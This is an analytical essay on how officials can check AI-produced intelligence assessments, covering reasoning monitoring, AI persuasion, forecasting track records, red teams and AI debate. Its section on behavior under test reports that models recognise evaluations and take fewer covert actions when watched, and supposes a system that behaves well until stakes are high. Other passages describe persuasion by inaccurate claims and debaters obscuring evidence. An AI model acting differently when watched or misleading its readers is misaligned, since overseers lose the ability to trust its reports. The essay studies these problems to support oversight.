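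The difficulty of the task also matters. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in August 2025 that when a hint was too complicated to use without working through it, models' written reasoning almost always revealed that they had used it. OpenAI researchers reported in December 2025 that monitoring the written reasoning of leading models, including GPT-5, caught misbehavior much better than monitoring only their actions and answers. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and their rates could be higher or lower. Officials usually see only a finished report, which the AI system may have written after this reasoning.

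Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the reader can verify the answer. They are right about claims a reader can check. A reader can confirm that line 14 of the manifest lists steel tubes, whatever led the AI system to cite it. But nobody can look up the 70 percent in the hypothetical assessment. If the analyst had typed "I think this ship is smuggling centrifuge parts" and the system had raised its estimate to agree, the probability would be too high even if all three claims were accurate and properly sourced.

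An official can check whether an analyst's opinion influenced the answer by having someone run the question again without it, which takes minutes. If the estimate drops from 70 percent to 40, the opinion had an effect that the stated reasons did not mention. Several runs are better than one because AI systems' answers often vary from run to run. The same method can test how much a piece of evidence mattered. If the estimate stays at 70 percent without the intercept, the intercept was less important than the report suggested. This method adapts the hint experiments to a new purpose, and it would miss any influence present in every run, such as a bias from training.

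### Persuasive writing

Good explanations also persuade people, whether or not they are true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 online text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the policy issues and been paid to research them. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the debaters moved people 8.3 points on average, compared with a chat about something else. The AI models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

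The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since received coaching. The limits also cut the factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75).

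People could barely tell when they were receiving false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The participants were members of the public, and the AI models were instructed to persuade them. An intelligence officer reading a report may be more skeptical, and a system asked for a neutral assessment may not push one side. The AI models' effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but that is too slow to be much help to an official who has to decide within the day.

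The result is another reason to limit a legible assessment to a few claims. Checking 37 claims at five minutes each would take about three hours, whereas checking three takes 15 minutes. The extra claims that can make a long report more persuasive also make it harder to verify. An official with a short assessment and time for questions might do better to check its sources than to ask the AI system to elaborate, since each answer is likely to add unchecked claims.

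### Advice that nobody understands

Some military writers think the most valuable AI advice will be the hardest to understand. In *Alien Oracles*, an article on the national-security website War on the Rocks, Hill and Blair (2025) argue that the more creative an AI system's strategy is, the less a commander will understand it. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, but it proved pivotal. Hill and Blair expect an AI system that has to justify such a strategy to give a comforting story that has little to do with its calculations. A commander who insists on understanding the plan may lose to an opponent who does not.

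The faithfulness experiments support part of this, since AI systems do sometimes give reasons other than their real ones. The argument from Move 37 is weaker. AlphaGo had trained on huge numbers of games under fixed rules, with a clear winner each time. No AI system can fight a real war thousands of times, and a simulated war is only as good as its assumptions about the enemy. Move 37 is also a success picked out in hindsight, since people soon forget strange moves that lose.

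A commander therefore needs to know how often a baffling plan is brilliant. Suppose that 5 percent of an AI system's plans are brilliant, and that 80 percent of the brilliant plans and 20 percent of the rest baffle commanders. Out of 1,000 plans, 40 would be baffling and brilliant, and 190 would be baffling but not brilliant. Only about 17 percent of the baffling plans would be brilliant, and so worth the trust that Hill and Blair hope to justify.

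A commander who can't follow the reasoning behind a plan can still test its assumptions and predictions. Hill and Blair's other example is from 1863, when General Ulysses Grant cut loose from his supply lines and marched deep into Confederate territory to attack Vicksburg from the rear. General William Sherman, who understood the plan, thought it reckless and advised against it. Its strangest premise was that an army could feed itself from the countryside. Grant already had evidence for that, because his troops had lived off the land for about two weeks the previous December after Confederate cavalry destroyed his depot at Holly Springs.

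Predictions can add to the evidence while there is still time to change course. Suppose the AI system predicts that if its plan is sound, an enemy brigade will stay where it is until tomorrow. Suppose also that such predictions come true 90 percent of the time when a plan is brilliant and 30 percent of the time when it isn't. One success raises the probability that the baffling plan is brilliant from 17 to about 39 percent, and a second, independent success raises it to about 65 percent. Predictions that would come true even if the plan were bad, such as that the sun will rise, don't help the commander judge it, so the system has to make predictions that would often fail if the plan were bad.

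This answers Hill and Blair only in part. A plan's advantage may come from thousands of small interactions, so every premise can be true while no one can follow the step from the premises to the recommendation. Hill and Blair propose giving the same problem to independently developed AI systems and letting a recommendation through only if their answers agree. That provides a form of second opinion but leaves the reasoning as opaque as before. Testing predictions also takes time, and some plans require an irreversible step before the first prediction can be tested. Grant could test whether his army would find food, but he could learn whether the Confederate forces would combine against it only after it had crossed the Mississippi.

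## Scored track records

When nobody can check an analysis before the deadline, an official may still be able to find out how often its source has been right. A track record is a set of past predictions, recorded in advance and scored against what happened. It takes months or years to build but only a minute to consult in a crisis. An official who relies on it trusts today's analysis because of the source's earlier ones, and even a very good source is sometimes wrong.

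### How scoring works

Scoring a source takes four steps:

1. Fix the question and the rule that will settle it. "Will tension rise in the Gulf?" has no clear answer. "Will Iranian forces board a merchant ship before 1 June, according to the US Navy?" does.
2. Record the forecast as a probability, with the date and the exact version of the AI system, where nobody can change it later.
3. Wait for the event or the deadline.
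4. Score every forecast, including the embarrassing ones.

The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If p is the probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average, and lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50 percent to everything scores 0.25.

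Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome rewards honesty. If an event has an 80 percent chance, a forecaster who says so can expect a score of 0.16. Exaggerating to 100 percent or hedging at 60 percent would worsen the expected score to 0.20. Counting how often forecasts fall on the right side of 50 percent doesn't reward honesty in this way, because forecasts of 60 and 100 percent count the same.

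Two Brier scores are comparable only if they come from the same questions. A forecaster who knows only how often such events happen scores 0.25 on events that happen half the time, but 0.0475 on events that happen 5 percent of the time. A company that advertises a score of 0.05 may simply have chosen easy questions.

### Calibration and telling cases apart

A good score depends on calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that events happen about as often as predicted, so about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent probability occur. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

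*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. In its example, 100 cardinals elect one of themselves pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the winner. A second forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5 percent to everyone else. This forecast is more useful but less well calibrated, because 20 percent of the front-runners win rather than the predicted 10 percent. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly favors the second forecaster, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first.

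An official needs a source with both calibration and discrimination. The official can't safely compare a poorly calibrated probability with a threshold for acting, and warnings from a source without discrimination don't identify the right ships.

### What human forecasters achieve

Intelligence analysts can forecast well. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts put a number on each forecast, such as a 1 in 10 chance that a country would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Their average Brier score was 0.074, and 94 percent of the forecasts fell on the right side of 50 percent. The score splits into three parts:

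Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The variance is the score the analysts would have received if they had given every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. Distinguishing more likely events from less likely ones lowered that score by about three-quarters, and imperfect calibration raised it slightly.

Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct much of it by reading the analysts' 60 percent as 75 percent and their 75 percent as 90. In the ship example, where the threshold for boarding was 62.5 percent, this correction would change the decision by raising a 60 percent forecast from this unit to 75. Mandel and Barnes advise other organizations to study their own forecasts before copying the adjustment.

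The main analysis left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because they were too vague to judge clearly as true or false. Other forecasts had no number because the analysts had written "could" or "might". Rough adjustments for these cases worsened the average score to no more than 0.097.

The Canadians looked far better than the political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, but Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, worried that the comparison might not be fair because the two groups had forecast different events. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), a second Canadian study, again found good calibration, good discrimination and underconfidence, this time in 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely". Most intelligence organizations do not track their accuracy, according to *Tracking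 accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), so few could run a similar study. An agency without such a record can't tell whether an AI system forecasts better or worse than its own staff.

Tournaments allow fairer comparisons because everyone answers the same questions. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, had competing research teams forecast several hundred geopolitical events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, which picked out the most accurate 2 percent or so of its volunteers and called them superforecasters. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably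 300 days in advance as regular forecasters could 60 days in advance.

### Where AI forecasters stand

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, matched a team of professional forecasters against a team of the best bots on public questions in each quarter from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The professionals came out ahead every time, though one of the four leads could have been chance. *AI forecasting in 2026* puts the bots' score in the last contest at −20 (95 percent confidence interval −29 to −11), where 0 means level with the professionals. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that the professionals still led and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

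ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in 2025 the best AI model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, behind the superforecasters' 0.081. Its later announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41 percent of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 percent. Failing to find a difference is weaker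 evidence of parity than showing that there isn't one, particularly for those two companies' entries.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. But the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same problem among its own caveats and planned a new human round for the fall of 2026.

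The other reason is that ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst Dominus calculated that by 11 August none of 527 forecasters had beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. An AI system could therefore score well on these questions largely by copying the market, but there is no market price to copy for a question such as what a particular freighter is carrying.

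On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reported. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, had already described recent tournament results as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests. Contests also reward bold forecasts. If many questions depend on one election with even odds, a forecaster who treats the result as certain has an even chance of scoring very well or very badly. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximize his chance of winning. Three AIs finishing in the top five is still hard to explain by luck alone, unless they all made the same bets.

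These systems are fast enough for most crises. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander asked one whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. In five minutes it gave a 7 percent chance, with reasons. But that was a specialized forecasting system, and his later post there, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. An official who receives an analysis from an ordinary chatbot shouldn't assume that a tournament winner's record applies to it.

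### Tests on past events

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so developers often use backtesting, which means asking an AI system about past events as if they had not happened yet. The system may already have access to the answers, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues found several ways this can happen.

The choice of question can give the answer away. For example, a tester in 2025 might use a question that could have been asked in 2021, such as whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. The tester must already know the outcome, and the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the answer has to be no. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10 percent in another, had become trivial in a similar way. On a third dataset, which an AI had generated from news articles, even weak classifiers could answer more than 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

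Search engines also leak information about later events, even when results are limited by date. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, one of the top results explained how the Electoral College works. Few people would have connected the two before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A model's official cutoff date, after which it supposedly knows nothing, is also unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the right date for a summit that November once a prompt told it that its cutoff was a month later, although it may have guessed.

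*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that telling a language model to forget knowledge from after a given day fails because the model cannot reliably judge which of its knowledge dates from before that day.

Paleka and colleagues say nobody can rule out that leaks inflated the published results, though they say they have no proof of it. An official can avoid this problem by counting only forecasts that the system made before anyone knew the outcome, as in ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup.

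### How many forecasts are enough

A short record says little, because luck has a large effect on each score. The number of questions, n, that it takes to tell two forecasters apart is approximately:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

Here d is the true difference between their average Brier scores, and s is the standard deviation of the difference from one question to the next. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The table uses an illustrative s of 0.2.

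| Difference in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 126 |
| 0.02 | 784 |
| 0.01 | 3,136 |

A gap of 0.02 separated GPT-4.5 from the superforecasters in 2025. The Canadian analysts produced about 220 scorable forecasts a year, so a unit working at their pace would need three and a half years to produce the 784 forecasts required to detect such a gap. An AI system could answer 784 questions in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to write them and wait for the outcomes.

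The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. In a tense region, dozens of them may depend on whether one ceasefire holds. If the questions come in groups of ten, and the differences within each group have a correlation of 0.2, the number of questions needed rises from 784 to about 2,200.

A source with an excellent average can also make occasional disastrous mistakes. Suppose a government wants to be 95 percent confident that an AI system makes a serious error, such as inventing a weapons cargo, in fewer than 1 percent of cases. It would need about 300 comparable cases without a serious error, because if the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing none in n cases would be 0.99 to the power of n, which falls below 5 percent at 299. If there were one serious error, the government would need about 475 cases. After 30 cases without one, the true rate could still be almost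 10 percent.

Few governments will ever have 300 comparable crises. At an illustrative four suspected weapons shipments a year, collecting them would take 75 years.

### What the record leaves out

Because real crises are rare, a track record consists mostly of routine questions and can look more relevant than it is. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions from 2024, of which 3,353 were about security and defense. Of those, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflict and followed a few templates, such as whether violence in a region would increase. The other 133 security questions were too few to detect even a 0.04 difference.

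The average Brier score also gives little weight to rare events, which are often the ones that matter in a crisis. Paleka and colleagues calculate scores for a test in which half the questions are even bets and the other half concern events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the even bets scores about 0.125. One who has no skill on rare events but improves somewhat on the even bets scores about 0.10, and ranks higher because lower scores are better. A government that wants warning of surprise attacks would choose the wrong forecaster if it relied on the average score.

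Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition is never met. An AI system might give a 70 percent chance that China will retaliate if American forces board its ship. If the commander then decides not to board, nobody will learn whether the forecast was good. Mandel and Barnes didn't score conditional forecasts, which made up 15 percent of the judgments in the Canadian reports, or explanations of past or current events, which made up another 25 percent. Yet a decision-maker choosing between options depends on conditional forecasts more than on any others.

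AI systems may be worse at conditional forecasting questions than at ordinary ones. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse, according to Astral Codex Ten. Specialists at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought in November 2026 that the systems still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions.

Acting on a forecast can also worsen its score. Suppose an AI system gives an 80 percent chance of an attack, the government reinforces the border, and the enemy decides not to attack. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64, the same as a false alarm. A unit whose warnings prevent attacks could therefore have a worse record than a unit whose warnings the government ignores.

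### Replaced models

A model's owner may replace it before it has a good record. In October 2026, *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A month later, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reported results for a forecaster that used GPT-5.1, which was already a year old.

The Pentagon aims to put new models into use within 30 days of their release, which leaves even less time. A new entry appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard after 50 days. A preliminary ranking is available after about 10 days, once at least 225 questions have outcomes. Under the table's assumptions, 225 questions are enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 0.037 or more.

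A track record also applies to the whole system, including its search tools and instructions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wanted to test a well-known AI forecaster from earlier that year in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, but had to leave it out because they could not rebuild it without a news service that was no longer available. An agency that changes the database behind its AI system may therefore have a new forecaster, even if the model stays the same.

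When a model is updated, one option is to keep using the old version while both versions forecast the same open questions. Waiting seems to sacrifice little accuracy, at least in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute estimated in 2025 that language models were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year, so a model six months out of date would score about 0.008 worse. Detecting a difference that small would take 4,900 questions. The delay could do more harm if the new version also fixed a serious fault, and the procedures a government sets up before a crisis would need to establish who decides when to switch.

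### Behavior under test

AI models can often tell when somebody is testing them. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, reported the same year that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being evaluated.

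Those experiments tested misconduct. Forecasting skill is harder to fake, because a system can't show more foresight than it has. But it could research a tournament question carefully and do much less research for a hurried request from a command center. A forecaster that recognizes a backtest also gets the kind of clue that gave away the answer to the question about the Queen.

The best protection is to score ordinary work. An agency can pick forecasts at random from the reports its staff already request, produced with the usual tools and time limits, so that nothing distinguishes the forecasts that will be scored. This would not expose a system that behaves well until the stakes are high. However many accurate forecasts such a system makes about grain prices, it could still give a misleading one about a missile launch.

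### Short-term indicators and separate scores

Agencies can collect relevant outcomes faster by asking about the small events that come before large ones, such as whether a certain brigade will leave its base this week or whether an embassy will send families home by Friday. At 20 such questions a week, an agency would have 784 outcomes in about 40 weeks. In a slow crisis, some of them would arrive before the main decision.

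Skill at these questions may not carry over to larger ones. Mellers's comparison of forecasts made 300 and 60 days ahead suggests that events get harder to predict the further away they are, but Mandel and Barnes found that the Canadian analysts' discrimination was about the same for forecasts over less than six months as for longer ones. Neither result shows whether a system that can predict a brigade's movements can also predict a government's decision to attack.

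Scoring each type of question separately helps show where a track record applies. Suppose 90 percent of an AI system's forecasts are about routine matters, with an average score of 0.08, and the other 10 percent are about military crises, with an average of 0.30. The overall score of 0.10 looks respectable, but on crises the system does worse than someone who always answers 50 percent. But dividing a record leaves fewer questions in each category. Detecting a gap of 0.02 in each of five categories would take 3,920 questions in total, so an agency should probably score separately only the few types its decisions depend on.

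### Checks that don't wait for outcomes

Contradictory forecasts can expose a mistake before the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup and a 40 percent chance of surviving the group stage, at least one number is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used this idea to test AI systems on questions without known answers. GPT-4 strongly contradicted itself on 11 percent of question pairs that asked whether an event would happen and whether it wouldn't, and on 59 percent of question sets linked by Bayes' rule.

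Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a player's chance of winning in positions without pawns or castling, yet in one case it changed the program's estimate of that chance by 69 percentage points. Such large contradictions weren't apparent from the program's playing record. They were very rare, but a deliberate search found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

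Consistency can also be a clue to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues (2024) compared language-model forecasters on ten kinds of consistency check. In one, forecasters gave the probability of an event, the probability of a second event if the first happened, and the probability of both. The product of the first two should equal the third. The size of the violations on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with the forecasters' Brier scores on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For a simpler check, that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent, the correlations were 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. The high correlations may not hold elsewhere, because the study covered a limited range of forecasters and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

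Easy checks are becoming less useful as models improve. *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, a 2025 study of AI forecasters, found that most of the models it tested did extremely well on two simple checks. Harder checks still show differences between models. Potash gave seven models short sets of records and asked for the probability of a conclusion, both directly and by way of an unknown fact that the model had to infer. The two answers should match, but they differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, and more for the others. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62.

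An official's staff could use the same check during a crisis. The numbers in the invented assessment of the freighter implied a 71 percent chance that "the hall" meant the centrifuge hall. The staff can give the system the same evidence in a new session, without the finished assessment, and ask how likely that reading is. If the answer is 50 percent, at least one of the system's numbers is wrong. Asking in several wordings helps, because Potash found that some contradictions were random and that averaging several answers would reduce them, while others persisted.

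The check doesn't show which number to believe. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers conflicted, the one reached indirectly was usually closer to the truth, but for DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 the direct answer had the smaller average error. Yuan and colleagues found that adjusting a forecaster's answers until every contradiction disappeared improved its Brier score by only 2.8 percent. They then trained a second model to reconcile related forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them, which removed 82 to 90 percent of the inconsistency, depending on the measure, and improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent.

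A forecaster can also be consistent but useless. One that answers 50 percent to every question passes several of the checks, including the one for opposite outcomes. A better forecaster could pass every check and still be wrong if it relied on one bad record, such as the old database entry for the school at Minab.

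## Adversarial second opinions from people and from other AI systems

Another reader may notice a bad record that consistency checks miss. An adversarial second opinion is a review by a person or system assigned to find flaws in the first analysis. Governments gave people this job long before AI, and an AI system can now attempt it in minutes. But the review is of little use if the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the original author.

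### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

Lawfare's *myth of the ai oracle* recounts that in 1973 Israel's military intelligence chief was certain Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. After the war that followed, military intelligence set up a small review unit to argue against its own prevailing assessments, nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra (Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely"). The unit can send its papers directly to senior decision-makers, so the analysts it criticizes cannot block them. It still existed when Hamas took Israel by surprise in October 2023, so a standing devil's advocate evidently can't guarantee that leaders will hear the right objection or believe it.

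People may also take an objection less seriously when they know that objecting is somebody's job. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested this in an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018). Participants had to decide how much compensation someone should receive, and saw arguments that the researchers had written and attributed to other group members. One member argued for a much higher sum than the rest. All participants saw the same arguments, but some believed this was the member's real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate.

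An early comparison of devil's advocates and sincere dissenters found that a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their initial view. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then found that people came up with more and better solutions when they faced a sincere dissenter than when they faced any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one whose real opinion matched the assigned role. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

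In the same interview, she said that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong. This could matter when there is an AI system in the briefing room, which one expert at the Carnegie Endowment workshop compared to having Henry Kissinger at the table. The workshop's report warns that under time pressure even experienced experts might go along with the machine.

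Formal dissent takes time, and some methods take longer than others. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group sets two opposing plans against each other. Among 25 groups given a complex planning task, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

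An AI system told to object is playing a role, so if Nemeth's results apply to AI, it will not open people's minds as a sincere colleague would. Its objections can still be useful when they point to something people can check. If an AI critic reports that line 14 of the manifest lists fence posts, anyone can look at line 14, whether or not the critic is sincere. A second system that reaches a different conclusion without being told to disagree is closer to a real dissenter.

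### The estimates of whether bin Laden was in Abbottabad

In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects their estimates from published accounts. The leader of the CIA team hunting him put the chance at 95 percent, and most advisers said about 80. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60. The lowest estimate, 30 or 40 percent, came from a red team, a group assigned to attack the assessment. John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* quotes Obama as telling his advisers "this is a flip of the coin". He ordered a raid on the compound, and bin Laden was there.

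The advisers gave different estimates from much the same evidence. Morell thought the differences came from past experience, which in his case included the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. Friedman said in an interview broadcast by WUSF (2014) that Morell told Obama he was deliberately giving a somewhat low figure because of that mistake.

Friedman and Zeckhauser calculate that estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent average 69 percent if all four are equally credible. They would give the red team's figure less weight, because the team had instructions to be skeptical. Leaving it out raises the average to 78 percent. Obama's 50 percent is well below both averages, so he seems to have given the low estimates extra weight. The red team, Morell and perhaps Obama had each lowered the probability to be cautious.

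This can lead to a bad decision because the losses in the calculation already account for caution. An official who particularly fears raiding the wrong house should count that as a larger loss, which raises the probability needed to act. Lowering the probability estimate as well counts the same fear twice. Obama's 50 percent and the average of 69 percent were both apparently high enough for him to act. But with the losses in the ship example, where the threshold is 62.5 percent, an official would act on 69 percent and not on 50.

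A red team might therefore help more if officials ask it for alternative explanations instead of a probability. A team whose job is to doubt will probably give a low number whether or not bin Laden is in the house, but it can also ask who else might live there. Friedman and Zeckhauser list another senior terrorist, a drug dealer and a rich recluse as possibilities, and each suggests different evidence to look for.

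### What a single AI-produced probability would hide

An AI system could have merged all the advisers' views into one figure. Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in the Time essay *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* that AI may give leaders back "their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, which appears to summarize the same essay, describes an imagined system that gives Obama a 63.7 percent probability. The decimal point makes the figure look precise, but the figure doesn't show who disagreed, what each adviser assumed or which evidence each believed.

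Friedman and Zeckhauser argue, by contrast, that a range of probabilities always implies a single number for anyone who has to decide now. Suppose one estimate is 40 percent, another is 80 percent, and the official has no reason to prefer either. This is like drawing a marble from one of two urns, one with 40 percent red marbles and the other with 80 percent, without knowing which is which. The chance of drawing red is 60 percent, and using any other number means favoring one urn.

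They are right about a decision that cannot wait. If it can wait, the disagreement matters because it shows how much new information could change the answer. With the losses in the ship example, an official at 60 percent should leave the ship alone and accept an expected loss of 36. If a phone call could establish whether 40 or 80 percent was the better estimate, the official would board in one case and not in the other, and the expected loss would fall to 22. When everyone agrees on 60 percent for the same reason, there may be no call that would help in this way. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend giving decision-makers one probability and saying how far new evidence might move it. An AI summary that did this, and identified the point on which the advisers disagreed, would avoid most of the problem Yarhi-Milo describes.

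### How AI debate works

AI debate creates disagreement on purpose. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that a false argument would be harder to defend than a true one when an equally capable opponent was looking for its flaws. A typical experiment runs as follows:

1. The researchers choose a question with two possible answers and assign one answer to each of two AI systems, the debaters.
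2. Both debaters read the source material and write an opening argument. Software marks each quotation that matches the source.
3. In later rounds, each debater reads the other's previous argument and replies to it.
4. A judge who has not seen the source material reads the debate and chooses an answer.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with hard questions about science-fiction stories. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often judges were right.

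| Judge | No help | One AI consultant | AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

People given debates were also good at knowing when they were right. When they could not question the debaters, they were at least 75 percent confident in their answers to 65 percent of the questions, and 94 percent of those answers were right. If their overall accuracy was 88 percent, about 77 percent of their other answers were right. An official could act on the confident judgments and spend the remaining time on the others.

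*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy resembles how an official usually works with one chatbot. It also notes that in earlier experiments, human judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, AI judges became less accurate when consultants were made more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were. A lone adviser's skill can support a right or wrong answer, but in a debate, the side arguing for the right answer benefits more from skill.

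### When debate helps and when it misleads

Debate seems to help most when the judge lacks information that the debaters have. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine kinds of task, with 128 questions each and AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout. On tasks where only the debaters had the source text, judges also did better with debate than when answering alone, except when the judge was the weakest model.

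When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the advantage of debate mostly disappeared. On text questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, debate slightly helped one mid-sized judge and made no reliable difference to another. The weakest judge did better alone, as did the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters. Officials in a crisis usually lack information because they have no time to read everything, so the results that favor debate are closer to their situation.

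Even then, reading the source is better if there is time. In both studies, judges with the full text did better than judges with a debate. The median story in Khan and colleagues' experiment was about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that AI models process), or very roughly 5,000 words. Reading a story of that length would take about 20 minutes. Reading a whole debate, which was at most 900 words, would take less than four.

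Debate can fail when the debater with the right answer argues badly. This was the most common reason human judges made mistakes in Khan and colleagues' debates, usually because the debater chose poor quotations. Stronger debaters should argue badly less often, but Kenton and colleagues found that they made judges only slightly more accurate. An earlier study by Julian Michael and others found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4.

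The results also depend on quotations that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right. Even a verified quotation can come from a record that is wrong, like the database entry for the school at Minab. A debater can also build an argument with so many steps that its honest opponent knows it must contain an error but can't find it. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

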